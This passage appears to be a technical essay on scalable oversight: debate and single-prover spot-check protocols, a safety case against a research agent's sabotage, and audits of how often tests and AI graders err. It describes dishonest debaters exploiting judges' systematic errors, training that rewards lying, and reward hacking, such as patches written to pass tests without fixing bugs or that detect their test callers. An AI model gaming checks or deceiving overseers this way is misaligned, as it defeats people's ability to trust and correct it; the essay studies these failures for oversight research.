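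Dai also objected that even a tiny allowance can let Bob make the oracle useless to Alice. In a debate about one particular computer program, for example, the oracle might report whether any given program will eventually stop. If μ is spread evenly over all programs, the programs relevant to the dispute are a minute share of the total, so Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her case without the oracle. This assumes that Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the question, as he does in the protocol with Cliff. Irving's reply did not address this objection.

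The same thing could happen in the billing dispute. To show that `monthly_total` returns 0 for an empty list, Alice might offer a sandbox run, the pandas release notes and an old bill for a customer who bought nothing. Together, these three separate pieces of evidence are a negligible share of the questions that engineers ask, so Bob can overwrite them all. More evidence helps Alice only if it takes up more than an ε-fraction of μ.

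A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single number was not enough to describe human error. Tired people make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated people make predictable ones that favor the manipulator. An ε measured in a trial without manipulation may therefore be too low for a debate where one side has learned to flatter the judge.

### One prover and random spot checks

Dai's second objection no longer applies if ε covers only the questions that the task must ask. The answers to those questions then make up the whole distribution, so nobody can alter all of them without exceeding ε. Chen, Kalai and Xi define errors this way in *How to Avoid Debate*, where a single model, the prover, has to convince the judge without an opponent.

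They treat a task as a computation that sends questions to an oracle, and call it ε-robust if the result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers change. In some tasks, later questions depend on earlier answers, so changing one answer may also change the questions that follow. Only the deliberate changes count towards the limit.

Consider a task with 1,000 oracle questions that is robust to 1% of wrong answers. If the prover claims a false result, any list of answers that leads to this result must contain more than ten lies. The judge does not have to find a decisive lie, as in a debate, because the lies are common enough for random checks to hit one. In the cheapest version of the protocol for robust tasks, the steps are:

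1. The prover carries out the task, records every question and answer, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot change any entry later.
2. The prover proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that the answers on the list lead to the claimed result.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, here 200, asks to see them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.
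4. The judge accepts the result only if the proof holds and all 200 answers match.

If more than 1% of the answers are lies, the chance that 200 random checks miss them all is at most 13.5%. About 460 checks bring it below 1%. Both numbers are far smaller than the 20 million samples in doubly-efficient debate, partly because the oracle's answers here do not vary.

Chen and colleagues give four protocols. In this table, σ sets the level of assurance, so a false result is accepted with probability at most 2^−σ. The counts omit constant and logarithmic factors.

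| Kind of task | Checks by the judge | Holds against |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | σ/ε | any prover |
| Robust, with questions in d stages that depend on earlier answers | σd/ε | any prover |
| Robust, with or without stages | 1/ε | provers with realistic computing limits |
| Any task, if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree | 1 | provers with realistic computing limits |

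A single check is enough in the last row because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. One false answer anywhere in the list changes the prover's polynomial almost everywhere, so a check at a random point will almost certainly reveal it. A database can be encoded as a polynomial of this kind, but human judgment has no known structure like this. This protocol also drops the robustness condition, so one wrong entry in the database may make the result false. The judge would confirm that the prover had used the database faithfully and would not notice the error.

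### Why the task has to tolerate errors

Without a condition like this, no protocol of this kind can work for every task. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* for an oracle that gives random answers. No proof system lets the judge verify every t-step task that consults the oracle with a number of checks that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the judge and prover interact over several rounds, or if a dishonest prover is assumed to have limited computing power.

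The proof uses two oracles that give the same answer to every question except one, which is chosen at random. If a task's result depends on that question, a dishonest prover who faces one oracle can present exactly the proof that an honest prover would give for the other. The judge can tell the difference only by asking that question, and 100 random checks among 1,000 possible questions will find it 10% of the time. In a debate, an honest Bob would point to the question, and the judge could resolve the dispute with one check. Without an honest opponent, the judge therefore needs a task whose result doesn't depend much on any single answer.

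Many tasks are not robust. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract, where a person would have to confirm that every passage is correct. This task is not robust if one bad passage makes the contract unacceptable, because checking 200 of 1,000 passages at random would miss a single bad one 80% of the time. It becomes robust if the question is whether at least 90% of the passages are sound and the true share is far from 90%.

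Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against random errors but does not by itself raise ε. Suppose 101 people judge each of the 1,000 passages and the majority decides. Changing the verdict on one passage now takes 51 altered answers instead of one, but the total number of answers has grown to 101,000, so the share that must be altered has dropped from 0.1% to about 0.05%. To raise ε, the conclusion must rest on several lines of evidence, so that it stands even if one of them fails completely. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise redundancy and which realistic tasks are robust enough. Li and colleagues show that ε-robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, a measure that also allows some answers to matter more than others.

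A follow-up paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on a small scale and replaces the cryptographic fingerprint with the trick Irving uses for Cliff. The judge restores the prover to a saved state before each question, so the prover cannot adjust its answer to earlier questions. The number of checks is again of order 1/ε. The guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the prover can leave notes for itself somewhere the judge does not reset.

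Guan and colleagues used the digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle and built robust tasks with 256 to about 67 million oracle questions. Across this range, the judge needed a median of about 76 checks to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. So few checks can give this much assurance only if the tasks tolerate many errors, with a tolerance of about 30% if the judge samples the questions evenly. At a tolerance of 1%, the same assurance would take nearly 2,800 checks. That is still very few for a task with millions of questions, but a task with 1,000 questions would take less work to carry out in full.

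### One allowance for two kinds of error

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural condition because "human judgment is already error-prone", and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. Their proof, though, uses robustness to handle lies by the prover. Spot checks show only that the share of answers the prover lied about is probably below ε, and robustness makes those lies harmless.

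The theorem's whole error allowance can go to the prover's lies because the oracle's answers are correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes this about both Chen and colleagues' protocols and doubly-efficient debate. In its own protocol, a person carries out the checks, and the guarantees depend on separate bounds for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly.

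If the oracle can be wrong, its errors and the prover's undetected lies both count toward the same error tolerance, ε. Neither paper draws this conclusion, but it follows from the definitions. Suppose a task tolerates wrong answers on 2% of questions. With a perfect oracle, the judge has to keep the prover's lies below 2%, which takes 2/0.02 = 100 spot checks. If the oracle misjudges 1% of the questions, the judge has to keep lies below the remaining 1%, which takes 200 checks. If it misjudges 1.9%, the judge needs 2,000. If it misjudges 2%, no number of checks can guarantee the result.

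In the worst case, the two shares add up. A prover that knows where the oracle errs in its favour can lie on other questions instead. Spot checks don't reveal the oracle's share, because the prover's answer matches the oracle's wherever the prover repeats the oracle's mistake. The judge would have to estimate the oracle's error rate some other way, and so faces the problem Dai raised about choosing ε.

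Random spot checks prevent one kind of steering, since the judge picks the questions after the prover has committed to its answers. But the prover may still influence which questions the task contains. A model that drafts the contract decides what the passages say, and it could favour clauses that lawyers tend to misread. If training rewards contracts that pass, the share of misjudged questions may grow beyond what the task can tolerate, even if the prover never lies about the lawyers' answers.

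### The safety case's assumption about human input

A safety case by Buhl and colleagues shows what depends on these error rates in practice. It concerns an AI agent that does research for its developer in a sealed data centre, and is meant to show that the agent cannot sabotage the work. The argument has four steps. First, training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. Second, an agent that plays well gives wrong outputs in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. Third, continued training during use keeps this fraction below a slightly higher limit, ε. Fourth, at that rate, the agent cannot do enough damage to matter. Here ε refers to the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong, not the share of questions that people misjudge.

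Nobody can check a debate's outputs against the truth directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with those of a hypothetical procedure that expands every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each branch. They then need to show that debate gives nearly the same outputs as this procedure, and that the procedure's outputs are mostly true. A mathematical proof could support the first claim. The second depends on the quality of human input, because the judges must reliably reward correct answers on the questions that debates actually put to them (the induced distribution).

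Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates as evidence about the rate of systematic human error. In mathematics, researchers could compare human verdicts with known answers, but the results may not carry over to other fields. In those fields, researchers could look for signs of known biases, but they might miss unknown ones. Nobody has established how low the systematic error rate would have to be. The safety case leaves out questions that depend on values, where people are more prone to bias, but Buhl and colleagues still expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

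They hope for better ways of collecting judgments, and for debate rules that let debaters block questions on which people are probably biased. Bob's overwriting rule is one attempt at such a debate rule. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research problems, suggests several ways to collect better judgments, such as giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's answers, letting raters discuss a case first and giving them more time. Pooling helps little when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, as is also true of a panel of AI judges, and weighting by confidence makes the result worse if people are confident in that mistake.

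If the assumption fails, the agent may still play the game perfectly and debate may match the hypothetical procedure exactly. But the procedure would be wrong wherever the judges are, so ε′ would limit only how often the agent departs from human judgment, not how often it is wrong.

Later safeguards would not make up for this. Training during use relies on the same reward, so it would reinforce answers that exploit the judges' errors. Buhl and colleagues add a further check for finished research papers. A version of the model debates whether the paper is sound, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes all n debates. This filters out random errors, but a systematic error could pass every debate.

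The last step of the safety case then fails too, because it relies on counting bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one session, and sabotage requires at least ten bad ones. If 0.1% of actions are bad and they occur independently, the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. If human error lets the true rate rise to 2%, the chance is over 99%. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible consequences. That accounts for severe errors, but not for more errors than the bound allows.

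Over longer periods, the expected damage has two parts. In the formula that Buhl and colleagues give, the total loss is at most of order

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of decisions. The first part is the cost of mistakes that training has yet to correct, and it grows slowly. The second comes from errors that training never corrects, because the judges do not recognise them, and it grows in direct proportion to T. With four times as many decisions, the first part doubles and the second quadruples.

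## Theory: how many checks a debate needs

The number of checks a debate needs depends mostly on whether Bob can find the flaw in a false argument. If he can, he points to it and the judge checks one place. If he can't, he has to guess, and the judge may need a thousand checks or more to catch Alice in a lie. Over that many checks, even a good checker will reject some true claims, so an honest Alice may lose.

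### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, measures the judge's effort by debate query complexity. It treats a question as a function f that takes n input bits and returns 0 or 1. Alice argues that the answer is 0 and Bob that it is 1. Both debaters know the input and have unlimited computing power. They take turns writing bits, and the judge then reads a few bits of the input and the transcript, using each one to decide where to look next.

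The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits the judge can read while the honest debater can still always secure the right verdict, whatever the opponent writes. The length of the transcript does not count, so the debaters may write a trillion bits even if the judge reads only forty.

The debaters can keep the number low by walking down a circuit that computes f, made of simple gates with two inputs each. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. Suppose the last gate is an AND and Alice claims that it gives 0. One of its inputs must then be 0, and she points to it. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob points to an input of the OR gate that he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit, plus this input bit. This is efficient for shallow circuits,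 but a computation of a million steps, each depending on the last, has a million levels.

### Pointing to one gate

A second method, cross-examination, makes the depth of the circuit irrelevant:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he can point to that instead, because it contradicts her own claim.
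3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs. Where a gate draws on the original input, the judge reads the input itself.
4. Bob wins if the gate is wrong or if it is the final gate and has the value 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true answer is 1, any list Alice writes that ends in 0 must be wrong at some gate, so Bob can always point to an error. If the true answer is 0 and Alice writes the correct values, there is no error for Bob to find.

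The pointer takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and checking the gate takes three more. The debate query complexity of f is therefore at most log₂(size) + 3. For a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰), this bound is 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and for about a billion gates it is 33. In return for this saving, Alice has to write out a million values for the first circuit instead of one bit per level.

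The name comes from an older technique that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). It lets a debater question a separate copy of the opponent, and was meant to stop a dishonest debater from shifting the meaning of its words. For example, Alice might falsely claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. She can defend either count by including 5 in whichever half Bob challenges. A copy of Alice that has not heard the challenge cannot adapt its answer to it. Writing down every gate in advance similarly keeps Alice from changing her answers to suit the challenge.

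Twenty of the 23 bits are an address, and the other three describe a single gate. The theory assumes that the judge reads them all correctly. If the judge had a 1% chance of misreading each bit, it would read all 23 correctly about 79% of the time. A mistake in the address sends the judge to a different gate, where Alice probably wrote the truth, so the judge misses her lie. A mistake in one of the other three bits can make a correct gate look wrong, so an honest Alice loses.

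The judge must also know what each gate is supposed to do. That is trivial for an AND gate but not for a step in the billing program. Alice could write out every intermediate value between a customer's purchases and the printed bill, and Bob could point to the line where an empty list adds up to 0. The engineer can find and read this line in seconds but can't rule on it without knowing what the servers would produce, which is what the outdated sandbox got wrong. The judge has little to read when the bit count is low, but the whole verdict can depend on one location.

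### What a judge can decide with so little reading

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, for example as n² or n³, however long it takes. PSPACE/poly also allows the computer a fixed, polynomial-size piece of advice for each input length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems in PSPACE/poly are exactly those whose debate query complexity is at most a constant multiple of log n. Irving and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that debate can decide everything in PSPACE, and the new theorem shows that the judge has to read almost none of the debate to do so.

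To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to the judge. They start with an ordinary debate in which the judge reads everything and computes a verdict with a circuit of polynomial size. Alice then writes out every step of that computation, and Bob points to one for a new judge to check. If the original judge's circuit has n³ gates, the new judge reads 3 log₂ n + 3 bits.

For the other direction, suppose the judge reads a·log₂ n bits for some constant a. Across all possible debates, such a judge can look at no more than about nᵃ different places. The debaters can therefore leave out the rest of the transcript, and the advice can be a table of polynomial size that lists everything the judge might do.

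The same counting gives a minimum. If f depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to reach any of them, which requires reading at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose at random where to look, and err up to a third of the time, lowers this minimum by at most three bits. The paper concludes that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". This overstates the result, because 20 is the minimum and the theorem allows any constant multiple of it. If the judge's circuit has n³ gates, the upper bound is 63 queries, which is still very few for an input of that size.

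All of these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so that Bob can find any flaw that exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the amount the judge reads stays logarithmic with weaker debaters, and how the budget changes when some steps require a human judgment.

### When Bob cannot find the flaw

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies the same method to tasks that involve human judgment. In her written record, Alice predicts what a person would say at each step, and the judge asks a person at most one question.

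But the record can become far too long. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps using shortcuts that it learned in training. No person can judge these shortcuts directly, and justifying each one takes another 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full record then has a million steps. Alice could instead write only the 1,000 shortcuts, let Bob choose one, and expand only that one, for a total of about 2,000 steps.

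The saving disappears in an obfuscated argument, where exactly one shortcut is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the flawed one, and he would have to expand them all to be sure of finding it.

Prover-estimator debate avoids this by asking Bob only to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, but it requires Alice's argument to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are linked. An early version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the researchers later found and fixed it.

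A conclusion that depends on all 99 of its sub-claims being true has ρ = 99. If one of them, chosen at random, is false, each sub-claim has only a 1/99 chance of being false, but the conclusion always fails. An honest Alice who can support a true conclusion only with arguments like this will lose on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because their protocol cannot distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones.

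### A limit on sensitivity

Li and colleagues build a simpler protocol on the same condition, which turns out to be identical to a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. To compute it, take every group of sub-claims whose joint reversal would change the conclusion. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every such group B add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

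ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every B.

If only large groups can change the conclusion, small weights are enough and ρ is low.

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, on the number of levels d, and on a limit for ρ. Alice states her answer, and the debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into q sub-claims and marks each one true or false. If her marks do not yield her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
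2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. This becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to the first step.
4. After d levels, the checker tests the claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the checker's, and Bob wins if it does not.

In the paper's example, an AI agent has written a social science study that relies on a statistical assumption. The parties agree to accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Say there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them qualify. If the assumption lacks majority support, at most 49 papers qualify, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without judging any of them himself, and his chance of picking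 one she lied about is at least 17/66, or about 1/4. The sensitivity is the inverse of this chance, so ρ is about 4.

Now suppose Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify. A single lie could have created this majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find it, so ρ is 50. With a limit of 4, he objects and Alice loses, even if exactly 50 papers do qualify. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people should be suspicious of a conclusion that rests on many fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is wrong.

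The rule is less reasonable for a mathematical proof, where every step has to be right and ρ equals the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require machine-verifiable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

The newer protocol, by Li and colleagues, also gives a stronger guarantee. Each debater's honest strategy is best whatever the other does, and this holds for each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, a good strategy for Bob depends on how Alice plays, and the protocol catches her false answers only on average over many questions.

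### The cost of guessing

At each level, Bob's random choice follows a lie with probability at least 1/ρ, so after d levels he reaches a false leaf claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 4⁵ = 1,024. Each debate ends in one leaf check, so the judge needs about 1,024 debates and as many checks, on average, to catch a lie once. At one check per second, those checks would take about 17 minutes. Checking the whole tree, with 99 sub-claims under each claim, would take 99⁵ or about 9.5 billion checks, which is about 300 years at the same rate.

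The cost depends heavily on the margin by which Alice's evidence supports her conclusion. This table assumes the same margin at all five levels:

| Papers that Alice says qualify, out of 99 | ρ | Average number of debates needed to catch a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 312.5 million |
| 55 | 9.2 | about 65,000 |
| 66 | 3.9 | about 880 |
| 75 | 2.9 | about 200 |
| 99 | 2.0 | about 30 |

A liar gains nothing by overstating the margin, because every extra paper she vouches for falsely is another lie for Bob to hit.

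Catching a lie takes 1,024 debates on average, but running 1,024 debates catches it only 63% of the time. Raising this to 95% takes about 3,070 debates.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats the checker as a black box that only answers questions. In their proof, the judge has an honest Bob and can see the entire tree of sub-claims, and the two can make m checks in total. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is always a set of leaf answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed, and the m checks hit that set with probability at most m/ρᵈ. Unless a check hits it, the judge sees the same evidence whether the conclusion is true or false. A judge who wants to be right 95% of the time in both cases needs at least 0.9 × 1,024, or about 922 checks. The proof assumes that every leaf is a different question.

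This bound counts Bob's checks as well as the judge's, so it does not contradict the cross-examination result. If Bob already knows which leaf is false, he can point to it and the judge needs only one check. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the judge's checks to one here too, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion leaves. If the checker's answers vary at random, that one check becomes the 20 million samples calculated earlier.

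### A checker that rejects one true claim in a hundred

If the checker is always right, as Li and colleagues assume, an honest Alice wins every debate. A single loss then proves that she gave a wrong answer, so the natural way to combine the debates is to reject her claim as soon as she loses one.

With a fallible checker, this rule is disastrous for honesty. Suppose the checker rejects 1% of true claims, with independent errors. Alice tells the truth throughout, and each of 1,024 debates ends with a check of a true claim. She survives them all with probability

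0.99¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 30,000. On average, she loses ten debates. For her to survive with probability 95%, the false reject rate would have to be about 0.005%, or one true claim in 20,000. With the 3,070 debates that catch a liar 95% of the time, it would have to be lower still.

Stopping the debate earlier reduces the number of checks. With three levels instead of five, Bob reaches a lie once in 64 debates, and an honest Alice has a 53% chance of surviving 64 checks. But the leaf claims are broader and probably harder to check. If that raises the false reject rate to 5%, her chance falls to 4%.

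### Repeating checks and allowing losses

If the errors are random, the remedy that needs the fewest extra checks is to repeat a check only when it goes against Alice. Suppose she loses a debate only if her leaf claim fails three checks in a row. A true claim then fails all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, and an honest Alice gets through 3,200 debates without a loss with probability 99.7%. Few first checks fail, so the repeats add only about 32 checks.

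This gives a false claim three chances to pass. If the checker passes 1% of false claims, a false claim still fails all three checks 97% of the time, so the extra chances make little difference. If the checker passes 20% of them, a false claim fails all three only 51% of the time, and the judge needs about twice as many debates to catch a liar.

Taking the majority of five checks in every debate also works, but it costs almost five times as much. The other option is to check once per debate and let Alice lose a certain number. This sounds lenient and cheap, but it is very expensive. An honest Alice loses 1% of her debates. A lying Alice loses slightly more, because Bob occasionally reaches her lie. The difference is

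J/ρᵈ = 0.98/1,024 ≈ 0.001,

where J is again the margin by which true claims are likelier to pass than false ones. The judge has to tell a loss rate of 1.00% from one of 1.10%. If the judge lets Alice lose up to 15 of 1,024 debates, an honest Alice passes about 94% of the time and a liar about 90%. Separating the two properly takes roughly 122,000 debates.

The table compares these rules for a checker with random errors at a rate of 1% in each direction, when a liar is exposed to a false leaf once in 1,024 debates:

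| Alice's claim fails if | Debates | Checks | Honest Alice passes | Lying Alice passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she fails one check | 1,024 | up to 1,024 | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| one leaf claim fails three checks in a row | 3,200 | about 3,230 | 99.7% | 5% |
| one leaf claim fails a majority of five checks | 3,070 | 15,350 | 97% | 5% |
| she loses more than about 1.05% of debates | 122,000 | 122,000 | 95% | 5% |

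The last rule also requires the judge to know the false reject rate almost exactly. If the judge assumes 1% and the true rate is 1.1%, an honest Alice will usually fail. Measuring the rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 checks of claims whose truth the judge already knows. These claims have to resemble the leaf claims that debates produce.

In training, the developer may not need a verdict on any one claim, because each debate produces its own reward. But the incentive to be honest is then only the difference of 0.001 per debate, and a slight bias in the checker can cancel it. Suppose the true leaf claims in a liar's argument are of a kind that the checker wrongly rejects 0.9% of the time, compared with the usual 1% for those in an honest argument. The liar then loses slightly fewer debates than the honest debater, so training rewards lying more than honesty. Repeating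 failed checks removes this bias if the false rejects are random.

### Errors that repeating cannot remove

If the checker always rejects the same 1% of true leaf claims, repeating the checks will not help. Bob's random choices will lead to about ten of these claims in 1,024 debates, so an honest Alice's chance of surviving every debate is still 0.003%.

She can protect herself from the checker's errors if she can predict them and has more evidence than she needs. If 70 papers qualify and she needs 66, she can mark up to four as not qualifying because she expects the checker to reject them. She wins by giving the checker's answers about those papers instead of the true ones. The theorem's guarantee covers this strategy because the theorem defines a correct leaf answer as whatever the checker would say.

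False accepts can do more damage, because Alice chooses the sub-claims. To defend a false conclusion, she needs 17 false sub-claims among the 66 she marks as true. Each of those 17 needs 17 false sub-claims in turn, and so on for five levels. At the bottom, 17⁵ of the 66⁵ leaf claims she marks as true are false, or about one in 880. If the checker reliably accepts these and makes no other mistakes, Alice wins every debate with a false conclusion.

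A checker that errs on 1% of leaf claims therefore makes about nine times as many mistakes as it takes to overturn the conclusion. If the mistakes were scattered at random, 17 of them would almost never fall among the same 66 sub-claims, and the conclusion would stand. But a debater who has learned which false claims the checker accepts can build the argument around them.

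## Audits: how often tests, search tools, simulators and AI graders are wrong

Many real checkers err far more often than the 1% in the last example, and most kinds err mainly in one direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) brings together 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to reward language models in training. Programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Code tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs, and AI graders by accepting wrong answers. All three patterns have exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a checker actually tests and who built it.

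Audits measure different things. Audits of code tests usually report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or the share of tasks on which an attacker succeeds. Neither is the false accept rate, a, which is the share of false claims that a checker passes. For example, if a checker passes every true claim and 10% of false ones, a is 10%. But if 90% of the claims it receives are true, only about 1% of the claims it passes are false.

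### Answer matchers

An answer matcher uses fixed rules to extract the final answer from a response and compare it with a key. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but the programs reject 7–14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these were rejected because of their language, formatting or notation.

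A checker's error rate can depend heavily on settings that few people look at. Another audit ran four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on the same set of rewritten answers, all provably equal to the originals. One configuration accepted 95.2% of them and another only 53.8%. An honest debater can avoid some of these false rejections if she knows the expected form and writes her answers in it.

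The same audit found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, an error anyone could exploit. If a judge used this checker to compare Alice's total in the prime-counting game with a known count, a total that was one too high would pass every time.

The answer key may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct, because the key was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed. In a sample of questions to be translated into database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

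### Tests of computer code

A test suite runs a program only on the inputs the test writer chose. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. When researchers expanded its tests by a factor of 80, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19–29%.

Gupta and Joshi also report that an attacker could pass a wrong fix on 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. That figure comes from the first version of Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, which has since been revised. Rajan took 49 tasks from two projects and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. It seemed to succeed on 14 tasks. For the revision, Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference fix and, if it wasn't a copy, ran both on several inputs. On three of the 14 tasks,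 the model had submitted a correct fix, which left 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%.

Some of the remaining patches were blatant. One checked which function had called it and behaved differently when called from two of the test functions. Another set security variables only for the exact file names in the test. In all, 18 of the 127 patches that Rajan ran passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. That is 14% of patches but 22% of tasks, because the attacker had several attempts at each task.

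A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on an average of 57.8% of the same tasks. Over three runs, it succeeded at least once on 35 of the 49. The tests had not changed, so the success rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

These rates may be too high for some purposes, because a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix can still be a valid solution. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates drop to 8.2% for the older attacker and 21.8% for the newer one. Both attackers also saw the first 30 lines of the reference fix. Without those lines, the newer attacker's rate was 32.0%.

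Models trying to solve the task produce fewer wrong patches that pass than deliberate attacks do. Rajan examined 873 accepted patches from the data used to train an open coding agent, and AI reviewers judged between 6.4% and 10.5% of them to be wrong, depending on how their verdicts are combined. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, the reviewers confirmed as wrong only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models (0.9%), while a single round of attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). The share of wrong patches depends heavily on the standard of proof, though. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, refuted 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, but it used different models and a different rule for confirming an error.

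Tests can still accept wrong patches after they are repaired. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. One of these patches was a lookup table of the test's 16 queries and their expected results.

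Tests can also reject correct programs. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Tests written by AI models are especially prone to this. When Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. An AI judge then assessed whether the new tests blocked the patches they targeted. Of its 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the test, 30 were wrong. In one run, the judge reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

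A checker that survives an attack can still accept wrong results. In Terminal-Bench-Science, programs grade numerical results from scientific tasks. An AI agent had up to an hour to fool each of 61 graders and failed every time. Rajan then corrupted the reference results for 40 tasks in simple ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One accepted a table in which every location was NaN, because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value.

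### Agents that look for a failing input

A checker can search for an input that breaks the program instead of running a fixed set of tests. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Arbiter to do this. Arbiter reads a programming problem and one candidate solution, runs its own experiments in a sandbox, and accepts or rejects the program. If it rejects the program, it normally has to supply code that generates a failing input. It never sees the official tests or a reference solution.

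The table shows Arbiter's errors on several sets of programs, judged mainly against the official tests. The contest programs come from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, and many are nearly right. The false accept rates for these programs are calculated from the precision and recall that Deng and colleagues report.

| Programs judged | False accept rate (a) | False reject rate (r) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
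| Contest programs, two easier divisions | 1% | 15% | 0.84 |
| Contest programs, harder divisions | 7% | 33% | 0.61 |
| Solutions by Qwen3-30B | 4% | 11% | 0.85 |
| Solutions by Qwen3-235B | 6% | 12% | 0.82 |
| Successive revisions by GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 3% | 0.88 |
| Successive revisions by Qwen3.6-35B | 3% | 4% | 0.94 |

Unlike ordinary tests, Arbiter errs mostly by wrongly rejecting programs. Its margin J is also more than 0.2 lower on the harder contest programs than on the easier ones, so a developer who measured J on the easier programs would overestimate it for the harder ones.

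Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Deng and colleagues compared two training runs, one of which penalised the model for accepting wrong programs. On the harder contest problems, 81% of the programs that model accepted were correct, compared with 78% for the other model, but it accepted 63% of the correct programs, compared with 77%.

A failing input is much stronger evidence than a verdict, because the judge can run it. If the input is legal and the program gives the wrong output, the program is wrong, whoever found the input. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove the program is right, since the searcher may have missed the bug. The judge also needs to know which inputs are legal and what the right output is. In this study, experienced programmers had to write an input validator for every contest problem.

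Deng and colleagues also used 1,046 programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Arbiter found a failing input for 51% of these in a single attempt, and GPT-5.5, without a sandbox, found one for 77%.

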